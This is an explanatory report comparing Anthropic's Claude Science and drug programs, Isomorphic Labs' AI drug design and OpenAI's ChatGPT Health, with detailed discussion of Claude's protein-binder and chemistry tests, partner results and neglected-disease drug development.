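# Anthropic, Isomorphic Labs and OpenAI in medicine: drug discovery and ChatGPT Health compared

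## What did the three companies launch, and how far can they be compared?

Anthropic, Isomorphic Labs and OpenAI apply artificial intelligence (AI) to medicine. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, develops the Claude AI models. It has offered scientists a research tool, Claude Science, since June 2026 and has begun to look for drugs of its own. Isomorphic Labs, a London company within Google's parent, Alphabet, uses AI to design drug molecules. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its product ChatGPT Health lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot and ask about their health.

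Anthropic and Isomorphic Labs are trying to make new drugs, while ChatGPT Health gives people information and advice, which limits how far their results can be compared. Journalists tend to mention these efforts together. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, for instance, presents Isomorphic Labs and ChatGPT Health as the corresponding moves by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. That grouping makes sense as business news, since all three companies want a place in medicine.

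### The launches

Anthropic presented Claude Science on 30 June 2026 at a livestreamed event for drug-company executives and researchers. Anthropic's *The Briefing* (2026) lists the speakers and program. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), the app lets AI agents search scientific databases, run analyses and draw figures. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task by itself. Anthropic released the app as a beta, an early version that may still change, to subscribers on its Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans.

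Anthropic announced its own drug programs at the same event, according to The Decoder, although the launch post for Claude Science does not mention them. Babu reported for Reuters that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, told a press briefing that the programs would be preclinical and focus on neglected diseases. Preclinical work is the work done before a drug is first tested in people. Neglected diseases are those that drug companies largely ignore because they expect little profit from treating them, and Anthropic includes rare diseases in this group.

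Much of the coverage followed in July, including WTOP News' *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool, plans its own studies* (2026) on 9 July and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) on 24 July. Claude Science is a product for other people's research, while in the drug programs Anthropic does the research itself, but both articles treat them as parts of one effort. Anthropic had entered the field before June, with the release of Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, as Kartal Allen (2026) recalled in *Anthropic debuts AI-driven pharma R&D tool, Claude Science*.

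Isomorphic Labs is much older. Alphabet founded it in November 2021 to build a business on the work of DeepMind, its AI laboratory. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Shape matters to drug designers because most drugs work by attaching to a protein, and a molecule can only attach where it fits. In the founding announcement (Isomorphic Labs, 2021), Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, described a "commercial venture" that would work with drug companies. He said he would lead it through its "initial phase" while continuing to run DeepMind, partly so that the two could collaborate. Five years later, he still runs both.

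Isomorphic Labs and DeepMind have always been close. DeepMind, which was renamed Google DeepMind in 2023, belongs to Google, while Isomorphic Labs is a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet. According to pharmaphorum's *Alphabet's DeepMind forms AI drug discovery unit Isomorphic Labs*, the new firm could draw on AlphaFold but would operate on its own. The two have nevertheless shared research and people. In 2024 they jointly presented AlphaFold 3, which also models how proteins interact with DNA and with drug-like molecules. Colin Murdoch was both president of Isomorphic Labs and chief business officer of Google DeepMind when Nolan (2025) interviewed him for *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI*. Max Jaderberg has since become president of Isomorphic Labs.

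Alphabet is no longer the only owner of Isomorphic Labs. The company first took outside money in spring 2025, in a round led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. State-backed funds from Abu Dhabi, Singapore and the United Kingdom joined in May 2026 (Bloomberg, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design*, 2026). On 17 November 2026 the company announced a further $5 billion in a round led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, in which Alphabet invested again. Isomorphic Labs described itself as a subsidiary of Alphabet shortly after its founding, and press reports still call it an Alphabet company. Alphabet's current share is less clear, because Isomorphic Labs (2026) gave no figure when it announced the November round.

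OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. It first admitted a small group of early users and put others on a waitlist, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). On 23 July it began to open the product to everyone aged 18 or over in the United States, including those on free accounts, on the web and on Apple's mobile devices. Users can connect records from US hospital systems and data from Apple Health, then ask the chatbot, for example, to compare a new laboratory result with earlier ones or prepare questions for a doctor. OpenAI now also calls the product "Health in ChatGPT". According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, but this figure covers all of ChatGPT, not just people who have connected their records.

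### How a drug comes about

A new drug goes through roughly the same steps whoever makes it. The details vary by country and type of drug, and researchers often go back a step or work on two at once.

1. Choosing a target. The target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, on which the drug should act. Researchers look for evidence, in genetics or in diseased tissue for example, that blocking or boosting this molecule would change the course of the disease. A mistake here can stay hidden for years, until a well-made drug reaches patients and does nothing for them.

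2. Finding and improving a molecule. Scientists search for something that attaches to the target and then alter it, round after round. It has to hold the target tightly and leave other proteins alone. It also has to reach the right tissue, last long enough in the body to act, and lend itself to manufacture. These demands pull against one another, so a change that improves the grip may make the molecule harder to absorb. The version that comes out of this work is the drug candidate.

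3. Animal tests. Before anyone takes the candidate, researchers give it to animals, usually of two species, to learn how the body handles it and at what dose it does harm. With this step the preclinical stage ends.

4. Permission to test in people. The company sends its laboratory and animal results, its manufacturing details and its plan for the first trial to a regulator. In the United States that is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the trial may start after 30 days unless the agency objects.

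5. Phase 1. A few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug. The main question is safety: which doses people tolerate, and what the drug does in the human body.

6. Phase 2. Up to a few hundred patients with the disease take it, and doctors look for first signs of benefit and for the best dose.

7. Phase 3. Hundreds or thousands of patients take part, and the trial usually compares the drug with a placebo or with the existing treatment. For a rare disease there may not be that many patients in the world, and regulators often accept much smaller trials.

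8. Approval. The regulator reviews all the evidence and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Only then may the company sell the drug, and it must keep watching for harms that the trials were too small to reveal.

Most candidates fail somewhere along this path. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, said at the June event that it takes roughly twelve years to get from candidate to approval, according to MedCity News.

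### Where each effort stands on that path

Isomorphic Labs has come furthest of the three, but it is still in the preclinical stage. It designs molecules (step 2), both for partners such as Novartis and Eli Lilly and for its own programs in cancer and immune disease. In May 2026 it had neither disclosed a molecule nor reached a trial, according to BioSpace's *AI-fueled Isomorphic bags $2.1B, the second largest biotech round ever*. By November it had more than 20 programs under way and positive preclinical results by its own account, but it still had not tested a drug in people. Hassabis said that its submissions to regulators were on track (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*). That would put its leading programs around steps 3 and 4, though outsiders cannot check this while the molecules remain secret.

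Anthropic's own drug programs are younger and, as far as outsiders can tell, less advanced. The company has named one group of diseases it is targeting, rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy, in which muscles waste away. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, discusses these programs. Anthropic has also built a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kauderer-Abrams confirmed the lab's existence in an interview for Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). A company needs such a lab, either its own or a contractor's, to test whether a molecule designed on a computer attaches to its target. The lab is therefore a sign of serious work on steps 1 and 2, but not evidence that Anthropic has a drug candidate.

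Claude Science is harder to place because it is a tool, and its users decide where to apply it. The biotechnology company Manifold Bio used it to pick targets, which is step 1. Anthropic describes the protein design and chemistry experiments in *Claude accelerates protein design* as belonging to the early stages of drug development. Other scientists use the tool for work that may never lead to a drug, such as long reviews of the neuroscience literature. If an Anthropic customer wins approval for a medicine, it will be difficult to tell how much Claude contributed.

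ChatGPT Health is for people with a test result they do not understand or an upcoming appointment. Unlike drug discovery, it does not lead to a trial of a new treatment. OpenAI describes it as a support for medical care and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". This wording matters legally because whether a product counts as a medical device under US law depends largely on its intended use. It also means that ChatGPT Health could reach the public within months of its announcement, whereas a drug that entered its first trial today would probably need most of a decade.

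The evidence for drugs and health chatbots therefore differs. A drug designer can measure whether a molecule binds to its target, and later whether patients who take the drug do better than those who do not. Researchers evaluating a health chatbot would ask whether it explains a test result correctly, sends people to a doctor when they need one, and improves their health. A drug that fails in Phase 1 has exposed a few dozen volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, whereas a chatbot's mistakes can reach far more people, most of whom will not think they are in one.

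OpenAI also works on drug research and has agreements with several large drug companies. Its GPT-Rosalind, an AI model for research and drug discovery from April 2026, is a closer counterpart to Claude Science than ChatGPT Health is. *Researchers say Anthropic's release of Claude Science will help* (Poltorak, 2026) describes Claude Science as Anthropic's answer to GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic's work in medicine isn't limited to research either, since it sells a product to hospitals and other care providers. A fair comparison therefore has to match research tools with research tools and advice with advice. Some cells of the table will stay empty because, for example, OpenAI has announced no drug program comparable to Anthropic's and Isomorphic Labs has no product for patients.

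### What the comparison can test

No common score could rank these efforts. Even the two companies that design drugs are hard to compare, because Isomorphic Labs has had five years and Anthropic's programs were about five months old by early December 2026. The absence of a clinical trial is informative about Isomorphic Labs, which has been preparing for one since at least the summer of 2025, but it means almost nothing yet about Anthropic.

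The companies' strategies, meaning which part of medicine each tries to change and how, are easier to compare than their results. Isomorphic Labs builds specialized models of molecules and bets that better design will produce better drugs. Anthropic bets on a general model that can run many kinds of research, and uses its own drug programs partly to learn what such a model lacks. OpenAI starts with patients, who already use its products in large numbers, and offers them ChatGPT Health.

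The three companies' business models differ mostly in how long each must wait for revenue. Anthropic can charge a laboratory for Claude immediately, whether or not the research succeeds. Isomorphic Labs earns money from its partners now but hopes to earn much more from drugs that do not exist yet. Murdoch told Nolan that it aimed to license its own drug candidates to other companies after early trials. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health on its free plan as well as its paid ones, so any return has to come indirectly.

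Depth of commitment means how much a company has put into medicine that it could not easily withdraw or use for something else. The amount of money a company has raised is a poor guide to this. The $5 billion that Isomorphic Labs raised in November is only for drug design, and the company has no other business if drug design with AI fails. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, according to MedCity News, but that money is for everything it does, and most of it would be as useful to a company that did no work in medicine. A wet lab and the biologists to staff it are a better sign of commitment, because they are of little use outside biology.

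## What does Claude Science do, and how well does it work?

Claude Science is an app that runs on the Claude models already included in a subscriber's plan, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Science (beta)*. It connects those models to scientific databases, provides ready-made procedures for common analyses, and can run large computations on a laboratory's own machines or on rented ones.

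Claude runs the specialist models that biologists already use, rather than replacing them. Each model does one job, such as predicting the shape of a protein or proposing a new protein. Claude chooses which models to use, runs them in a sensible order, and deals with file formats, installation problems and failed jobs. People in the field call this orchestration, and until recently it took up much of a computational biologist's week.

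### From an instruction to a result

A scientist starts a session with a request in plain language, such as to screen for a promising drug compound (an example from MedCity News). A coordinating agent drafts a plan and, if the job is large, starts more agents to handle parts of it.

The agents then gather data. At launch the app could query more than 60 scientific databases, including UniProt (protein sequences), ClinVar (links between genetic variants and disease) and ChEMBL (the effects of drug-like compounds). Each has its own format and query language, which a biologist would normally have to learn. A laboratory can also connect its own data. If a procedure works well, users can save it as a "skill", a set of instructions they can reuse in later sessions.

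Next Claude writes the code for the analysis and runs it. Small jobs can run on the scientist's laptop. Claude submits big ones to the laboratory's computing cluster or to the laboratory's account with Modal, a company that rents out processors. The app asks before it uses a new resource, and the user can review or revoke each decision. The app runs where the data are, so large or sensitive datasets can stay on the laboratory's machines. Everything in the prompts and Claude's replies still passes through Anthropic's systems.

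At this stage, Claude Science uses specialist models, several of them through a toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The toolkit includes Boltz-2 and OpenFold3, which predict molecular structures, and Evo 2, which models DNA. It also contains faster versions of routine software. In one example from NVIDIA, preparing and sorting data on 1.3 million cells takes 25 seconds instead of 52 minutes. The speedup comes from the software and the chips, so a good programmer could get it without Claude.

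Claude Science gives the scientist figures, tables or a draft manuscript. Each figure comes with the code that made it, the software environment, a plain description and the whole conversation. A separate reviewer agent looks for wrong citations, numbers with no traceable source and figures that do not match their code, but it is also an AI model and will miss some errors. The saved record is probably the better safeguard because a colleague can rerun the code months later, though a rerun will not show whether the scientist chose the right analysis.

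### Reports from early users

Early users mostly report saving time. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the brain tumor center of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), studies how thousands of small inherited variants add up to a person's risk of glioma, a brain tumor. He told Anthropic that the app let his group do these analyses in about a tenth of the previous time. His group also validated the results independently, which makes this the most useful of the launch stories.

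Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, built a system of about 20 skills for writing literature reviews. Some agents read thousands of papers and store the main claim and number from each. Others write the sections, and reviewer agents check the citations. A single review could previously take his team up to two years. He now has about ten, many of them over 100 pages. It is too early to say how good they are, because his team is still working with experts to improve the AI critics.

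In the best-known anecdote about Claude Science, a scientist quoted on the product page could not explain something in RNA sequencing data, which show which genes are active in a sample. Claude Science immediately found the cause, a laboratory virus that had contaminated the samples. "We spun our wheels on this for the better part of a year," the scientist recalled. The account is plausible, because software that searches all the data will sometimes catch what a busy team has stopped looking for, but the quotation comes without the data, and a routine search for foreign sequences might have found the virus just as fast.

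Anthropic selected all these stories, and none includes a comparison group. Scientists at Northeastern University who had no stake in the product told Poltorak, for an article published on launch day, that they expected it to speed up drug discovery, but this was a forecast. Large companies have since adopted the app, including Novo Nordisk, as *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reported. However, a company's decision to use a tool also reflects what the company expects the tool to do.

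### The protein design test

An experiment that Anthropic published on 18 August 2026 provides much better evidence. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how Claude designed minibinders from scratch. Minibinders are small proteins that bind to a chosen target. A specialist using current software still needs days or weeks to design them for each target, and spends most of that time moving results from one program to the next.

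Anthropic picked 16 targets, most of them standard benchmarks, and obtained usable results for 15. The other, one form of a protein called GDF-8, clumped together in the laboratory and spoiled the measurements. Anthropic used two models, Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos Preview. Both worked inside Claude Science, with internet access, a collection of papers on protein design, and a long prompt on how to run such a project.

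Claude worked in two modes. In the first, one session covered 13 of the 15 targets. In the second, each target had its own sessions, which is closer to how a protein engineer works. Mythos Preview ran in both modes, while Opus 4.8 ran in the second mode on only three targets. The computing limits are in hours on one NVIDIA H100, a data-center processor.

| Run | Time limit | Computing limit | Hit rate |
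|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, joint session | 48 hours | 12,500 processor-hours | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, joint session | 48 hours | 12,500 processor-hours | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 24 hours per session | 2,500 processor-hours per target | 35.1% |

For each target in each run, Anthropic asked for 30 designs. Claude chose a spot on the target and had design models propose shapes and amino-acid sequences to fit it. Other models then predicted whether each design would bind to the target. After several rounds of improvement on the computer, Claude picked the designs to send out. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports 24 combinations of tools across the runs. Anthropic's staff approved access requests, kept the machines running and ordered the proteins, but gave no scientific advice once a run had begun.

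Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Adaptyv, which runs an automated laboratory, made its proteins without living cells and measured binding at five concentrations of the target, each in duplicate. It did not know which Claude model had designed which protein. Twist Bioscience grew its proteins in a line of human cells and tested both purity and binding. It reports in *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* that it tested 1,260 designs in under three weeks. Both companies sell such tests, and Anthropic was the customer, so they had reason to welcome favorable results. Still, they took the measurements themselves, and Anthropic released the designs and experimental data for others to check.

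Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound their target, and Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. Binding can be weak, however, and a drug usually needs to bind tightly so that a low dose is enough. Laboratories express binding strength, or affinity, as the concentration at which half of the target molecules have a binder attached, so a smaller number means tighter binding. Anthropic calls anything below 10 nanomolar high affinity. Claude reached that on at least six targets, and on at least four it matched or beat the best affinity previously reported.

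Opus 4.8 successfully designed binders for TNFα, an inflammation signal that the arthritis drug Humira blocks. TNFα is a hard target because a binder has to fit into a groove between two protein units. Some of the designs also bound the monkey and mouse versions, which would matter for animal tests. Mythos Preview, the stronger model overall, failed on TNFα, and Anthropic does not know why. Each run had 30 designs per target, so chance may have played a part.

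Claude failed completely only on maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein whose smooth, water-loving surface gives a binder little to attach to. None of the 90 designs was confirmed to bind, although one gave a weak but reproducible signal. On BBF-14, a barrel-shaped protein that does not exist in nature, Claude found three binders, all with modest affinity. Hit rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%, so the averages depend heavily on which targets Anthropic chose.

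### Is that better than human designers?

Anthropic compares its hit rates with the 10–15% that it calls typical of protein design today. It took that figure from Proteinbase, a public database of designs and laboratory results. Proteinbase and one other large collection together hold about 770 binders from 5,700 designs, or 13.5%. But many groups made those designs, at different times and for a different mix of targets. The baseline is therefore a rough measure of the field's results so far and cannot show how well a good team would do now on these 15 targets.

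Adaptyv made a closer comparison, using public competitions it had run on several of the same targets and counting only entries of the same kind, small binders designed from scratch. On TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, Claude's hit rate was 80%, against 38.3% in the competition. On RBX1, Mythos Preview reached 40% when working on one target at a time, against 3.7% for the participants. Claude's best binder also beat the winner in five of six competitions, all except the one on Nipah virus.

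Most of the targets were well known, so a model with internet access could have read about what had worked on them before. To guard against this, Anthropic included 15-PGDH and GDF-8, from Adaptyv's most recent competitions, and had Claude check that its designs were original. On 15-PGDH, Claude's success rate was more than three times the rate on Proteinbase. Its best design had an affinity of 33.4 nanomolar, about fifty times tighter than the previous best of 1,700 nanomolar. Looking up old answers therefore can't explain all of Claude's results, though its best 15-PGDH design still doesn't meet Anthropic's own threshold for high affinity.

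In *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, the computational biologist Claus Wilke (2026) asked how Claude could beat human experts who used the same tools. He considered more computing, newer tools, familiar targets and luck as possible explanations. He also objected that Claude had done no science that moves the field forward. For example, it did not compare design methods by experiment or test how changing a setting affected laboratory results. It produced one batch, and the project ended. Adaptyv makes the same point more kindly, calling the test an open loop and proposing that an agent should next learn from the results of each batch.

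Two days later Wilke had an explanation that satisfied him, taken from a video by Brandon Frenz, a biochemist with more than ten years of experience in protein design. Wilke's *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (2026) credits ESMFold2, an open model that the research organization Biohub had released a few months before. Claude used ESMFold2 to score designs, and the model seems to pick out real binders better than older models do. The person who wrote Anthropic's prompt had specified ESMFold2, so Claude did not discover its advantage itself.

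The prompt runs to about 16,000 words, and Wilke likens it to a doctoral thesis on the subject. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, thinks it may be the most interesting part of the whole release, because it sets out which tools to use, which scores to trust and what tends to go wrong. So when Anthropic reports minimal human involvement, it means involvement after the start, since a great deal of human expertise went into the prompt. But an expert only has to write such a prompt once, and Anthropic has published this one. Horsman thinks the real advance is that someone who is not a protein designer can now run a campaign in ordinary language.

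Claude had a generous computing budget, but that probably does not account for the hit rate. Wilke estimated that leading groups spend similar amounts. Frenz thought that Claude had wasted most of its budget, perhaps spending about $20,000 on a job that an expert running the right tools directly could do for less than $200. He is building a commercial platform for protein design, so he has an interest in the cheaper route. His tutorial shows how to make designs that pass the same computer filters as Claude's, but passing those filters is easier than binding in a laboratory. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, Claude is an expensive way for experts to design binders.

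In Anthropic's comparison, Mythos Preview had a hit rate of 26.7% when it worked on several targets in a joint session and 35.1% when it worked on one at a time. But it could spend up to 2,500 processor-hours on each target in the single-target runs, while the joint session's shared budget came to fewer than 1,000 per target. The joint session also left out two targets, 15-PGDH and GDF-8. The improvement may come from closer focus, the larger budget or the different set of targets.

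A cleaner test would give experienced designers the same targets, tools and budget as Claude and send both sets of designs to the laboratory without labels. Nobody has done that yet. The existing results support Adaptyv's conclusion that Claude can run today's protein design software at about the level of an expert. That ability is very useful to a laboratory without such an expert.

The minibinders Claude designed are still a long way from being drugs, and they are not a standard type of medicine. Most drugs are either small molecules, the kind that go into pills, or antibodies, and Claude designed neither in this test. Adaptyv notes that the proteins have passed only the first step and still need to be tested for stability, useful effects in living cells, and safety in the body. Anthropic also plans further measurements to confirm the hit rates and affinities. Not every subscriber could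 repeat the experiment in August, because Anthropic blocked protein design in its strongest public model for fear of misuse.

### The chemistry test

The same publication describes a smaller experiment on a more ordinary task, checking that a compound chemists have made is the right one and that it is pure. To confirm its identity, chemists often use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which produces a series of peaks that correspond to the hydrogen atoms in the molecule. To check purity, they use liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS), which separates a sample into its components and weighs their molecules. The measurements take only minutes, and most of the work is interpreting the results.

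Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5, a commercially available model, a short prompt and the raw files for one routine sample from a contract laboratory. Claude had none of the instrument manufacturers' software. It worked on the NMR and LC-MS analyses at the same time, and finished the NMR in 23 minutes and the LC-MS in 19. It measured the purity as 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%, and its hydrogen counts were within 0.08 of the laboratory's for every peak.

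Some of the details are more impressive than the match. The LC-MS files were in an undocumented format, so Claude worked out how to read them and checked its reading against the totals the instrument had recorded for all 2,664 scans. In the NMR data, it identified four broad peaks as probably coming from hydrogens attached to nitrogen or oxygen. It proposed adding heavy water, which makes such peaks shrink or vanish, and the laboratory had already done this. When Claude received the second file, it first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked, found that only two had, and corrected the report.

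How much time this saves depends on what Claude is compared with. Anthropic estimates that manual analysis usually takes half an hour to an hour per sample. But the contract laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on work per NMR spectrum, much less than Claude's 23 minutes. The laboratory delivered its finished report four days after the first measurement, mostly because samples had to wait their turn. The benefit of using Claude is that a chemist can do something else while it works. Anthropic made the comparison itself, on a single sample, so the result shows that Claude can do the analysis but not how often it would make mistakes.

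### Faster biology models

Anthropic acknowledged in September that the protein test had used more computing than most protein designers could afford, up to $10,000 per target. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports an attempt to lower that cost. In just under four weeks, an internal research model working in Claude Science rewrote the code of more than 30 open models that predict or design biological molecules, making them about four times faster on average. In an earlier round, Claude Mythos 5.1 had sped up seven such models by up to 2.5 times.

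The model also created a low-memory mode. Predicting the structures of larger molecules takes more memory, which limits what a laboratory can study on its own machines. The new mode handles systems of more than 10,000 units (each an amino acid, a building block of DNA or RNA, or an atom of a smaller molecule) on a single server with NVIDIA processors.

Anthropic made these measurements itself, but it is releasing the code, so any laboratory with the right hardware can check them. This may be the most widely useful result of the year, because scientists can run the faster models whether or not they pay for Claude. The speedup does not improve the models' predictions. If the fourfold gain applied to every step of a protein project, a $10,000 budget would fall to $2,500, which is still far more than Frenz thinks an expert needs.

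Anthropic announced a protein design competition with Adaptyv at the same time, with up to $1 million in Claude credits and laboratory tests for more than 5,000 designs, about four times as many as in the August test. The competition could show how well Claude does when many different people use it, which a single prompt by Anthropic's own experts could not show.

### Results from six partners

The October report moves from tests that Anthropic set up itself to work inside other organizations. Anthropic had spent several months on joint research with BigHat Biosciences, Bristol Myers Squibb, Divergence Labs, Enveda, Generate Biomedicines and The Column Group. It had also bought the tiny company Mithril Medicine for its own drug programs. *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, a Chinese-language account by 龙, gives the results for each partner. Anthropic took part in the work, published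 the figures and sells Claude to companies like these partners. Some of the work used Anthropic tools other than Claude Science, so the results are evidence about Claude more than about the app.

Enveda offers the clearest comparison. Its manufacturing chemists spent up to 75% of their time on documents, so the company built a system that passes manufacturing records to Claude and flags possible problems. In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven more that they had missed. The reviewers' own time fell by 89%, from over 25 hours to under three. The time saved in daily use will depend partly on the number of false alarms, since a person has to check each one. Claude also drafted two regulatory documents for Enveda. One took four hours, where people usually need about three months, but the four hours don't include the careful checking a draft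 needs before it goes to a regulator.

BigHat combines AI with an automated laboratory to improve antibodies. It tested about 1,010 variants in roughly ten weeks. Partway through, Claude and the researchers went back to the raw data and changed what they measured and how they ran the experiments. According to 龙, the best version bound its target more than ten times as tightly as before. One candidate aimed at cancer cells stayed stable at temperatures 18°C higher, and another clumped together more than a hundred times more slowly. These are large improvements in properties that matter for manufacturing. But BigHat was already good at this, and the comparison is with earlier versions of the molecules, so we can't tell how far the same team would have got in ten weeks without Claude.

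Generate Biomedicines works on CAR-T therapy, in which doctors equip a patient's immune cells with a receptor that recognizes cancer. The treatment works against some blood cancers, and Generate wants to extend it to solid tumors. Six of its scientists used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to redesign part of the genetic instructions that the cells receive. One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version. In laboratory tests, immune cells that carried it made roughly ten times as much of the receptor, killed tumor cells more effectively and stayed active longer. This example at least includes a direct comparison with the standard design, but the tests took place in cells, and many therapies that looked good at that stage have failed against solid tumors.

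Divergence Labs is looking for a new kind of food allergy drug. Allergic reactions depend on IgE, an antibody that sits on immune cells and triggers them. The company wants a drug that pulls IgE off these cells, which drugs that only neutralize IgE in the blood don't do. Claude turned that goal into a detailed design and then, in about a month and with almost no help, generated about 35,000 antibody designs. Early screening found three that bind IgE and 20 that strip it from cells, and three of those 20 did better than the existing standard drug. Those three matter more than the total number of designs, which a computer can generate easily, but they still have to show the same effect outside a screening test.

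The last two partners have fewer measurable results so far. The Column Group, an investment firm, is setting up a company called Pleiades, where small teams are meant to run more drug programs than usual, and more difficult ones. Its first Claude skill is used to evaluate whether a target is worth pursuing, and has so far been applied to 45 pairs of targets and diseases. It will take years to find out whether those assessments are right.

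Bristol Myers Squibb joined last and uses Claude to plan early clinical trials and estimate their chances of success. Michael Pourdehnad, a senior vice president there, reported that one prompt produced a complete first analysis that would normally take people days. This is one executive's estimate of time saved, and it doesn't show whether the analysis led to a better trial. The two companies plan to look at success rates when they expand the work in 2027. MedCity News reported that at the June launch Chris Boerner, who runs Bristol Myers Squibb, described real gains from AI at his company but warned the industry against promising to cure cancer in our lifetime.

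## What is Anthropic doing about neglected diseases?

Anthropic promised on 30 June 2026 to look for drugs itself, as well as selling tools to companies that do. WTOP News quoted Kauderer-Abrams as saying, "We've decided to start running some drug programs ourselves." The promise covered preclinical work on neglected diseases, but in late July Anthropic had not disclosed which ones, according to ASCO AI in Oncology.

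The company gave two reasons, its mission and the experience it would gain. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, although The Decoder calls its mission "nonprofit". In describing its life sciences work, Anthropic counts faster scientific progress as a core part of its "public benefit mission". The experience is useful because a company that runs drug programs finds out where its models fail and can then build better tools for the rest of the industry. Anthropic also avoids competing with its customers by working on diseases they have passed over.

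A promise of preclinical work does more for Anthropic's aim of gaining experience than for its mission. Anthropic could learn a great deal about choosing targets and designing molecules from a program that ends with tests in mice, but patients benefit only if someone also takes the drug through trials, manufactures it and delivers it.

### Why drug companies pass over a disease

A drug company has to recover the cost of all its trials, including those of drugs that fail, from sales of the few that succeed. Drugs for rare genetic disorders and drugs for tropical infections are both unlikely to earn enough to do this, for nearly opposite reasons.

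Drugs for rare diseases are hard to develop because each disease has so few patients. According to Biohub's *Rare disease research*, there are more than 10,000 rare diseases and 400 million people living with one, yet fewer than 5% of the diseases have an approved therapy. Each disease is a separate market of a few thousand people, or sometimes a few dozen. Trials are slow to recruit patients. Doctors may have seen too few cases to know how the disease progresses untreated, which makes it hard to tell whether a drug has slowed it.

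But insurers and health services in rich countries will pay very high prices for a rare disease drug that works. Several gene therapies cost more than $2 million per patient. Governments help too. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 covers drugs for diseases with fewer than 200,000 American patients. It gives the company seven years without a competing version of the same drug for that disease, a tax credit for a quarter of its clinical testing costs, and an exemption from the FDA's application fee. The European Union has a similar law.

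A company that wins approval for a drug for a rare childhood disease can also receive a priority review voucher, which requires the FDA to aim for a decision on another drug in six months instead of ten. The holder can sell the voucher, and buyers have usually paid around $100 million or more because a few extra months of sales of a popular drug are worth that much to them.

Tropical infections such as sleeping sickness, Chagas disease and leishmaniasis have plenty of patients. Chagas disease alone infects several million people, most of them in Latin America. But the patients and many of the health systems that treat them are mostly poor, and no price they could afford would repay the cost of development. Seven years without competitors is therefore worth little to a developer. Since 2007 the United States has also offered vouchers for tropical disease drugs. These help because their value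 doesn't depend on sales of the drug, but the developer gets one only at approval and has to fund the trials long before.

A disorder caused by one faulty gene is a sensible place for a newcomer to start. At the June event, Narasimhan described choosing the right target as the biggest remaining challenge in drug development. For a single-gene disorder, part of that work is already done, because geneticists know which protein is missing or broken. Researchers can often reproduce much the same disease in mice by disabling the same gene. A drug that works may also have a large effect, which a small trial can detect.

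Knowing which gene causes a disease is still far from having a treatment. Most drugs block a harmful protein, but many inherited disorders are caused by a missing one, and replacing a protein is much harder than blocking it. Geneticists linked the LAMA2 gene to a muscular dystrophy in 1995, and more than thirty years later no approved drug treats the cause of that disease. It is now the focus of one of Anthropic's two public programs.

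### The review of 100 diseases

In June, Anthropic also showed how Claude might help choose among many diseases. According to The Decoder, Claude reviewed 100 rare genetic diseases in under an hour and flagged 32 candidates for computational screening, a computer search for molecules that might act on a target.

At the same pace, Claude could go through all 10,000 rare diseases in about four days, including the many that no specialist has ever assessed for drug development. A flag presumably means Claude found the basic requirements for a drug search, such as a known gene, a protein whose shape researchers know or can predict, and some reason to think a molecule could help.

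It doesn't mean that such a molecule exists, because the search for one hasn't begun. The 32 is also hard to interpret without an error rate. Specialists might immediately reject half of the flagged diseases, and some of the 68 that Claude left out might be better choices. To estimate the error rate, specialists could judge the same 100 diseases without seeing Claude's answers, or researchers could wait to see how many of the 32 lead to a molecule that binds in the laboratory.

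The two drug programs that Anthropic has since made public came from a small company it bought, not from this review. The company had chosen which diseases to work on before the purchase.

### The laboratory and the grants

In May, SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) described wet labs that Anthropic had opened for its own basic research, so the company had hardly hidden its wet lab when Reuters reported in September that it had "quietly" set one up.

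Kauderer-Abrams explained at the SynBioBeta conference why biology is hard to teach to a model. In mathematics and programming, a developer can give a model many problems whose answers are clearly right or wrong. Biology often has no "single unambiguous source of truth", and even when experts agree, they may all be mistaken. A laboratory can supply some of the missing answers, for example by testing whether a designed protein attaches to its target. The wet lab would therefore be useful for teaching Anthropic's models even if it never produced a drug. Its role in the muscular dystrophy programs is unclear, and outside laboratories did the experiments behind the results published so far.

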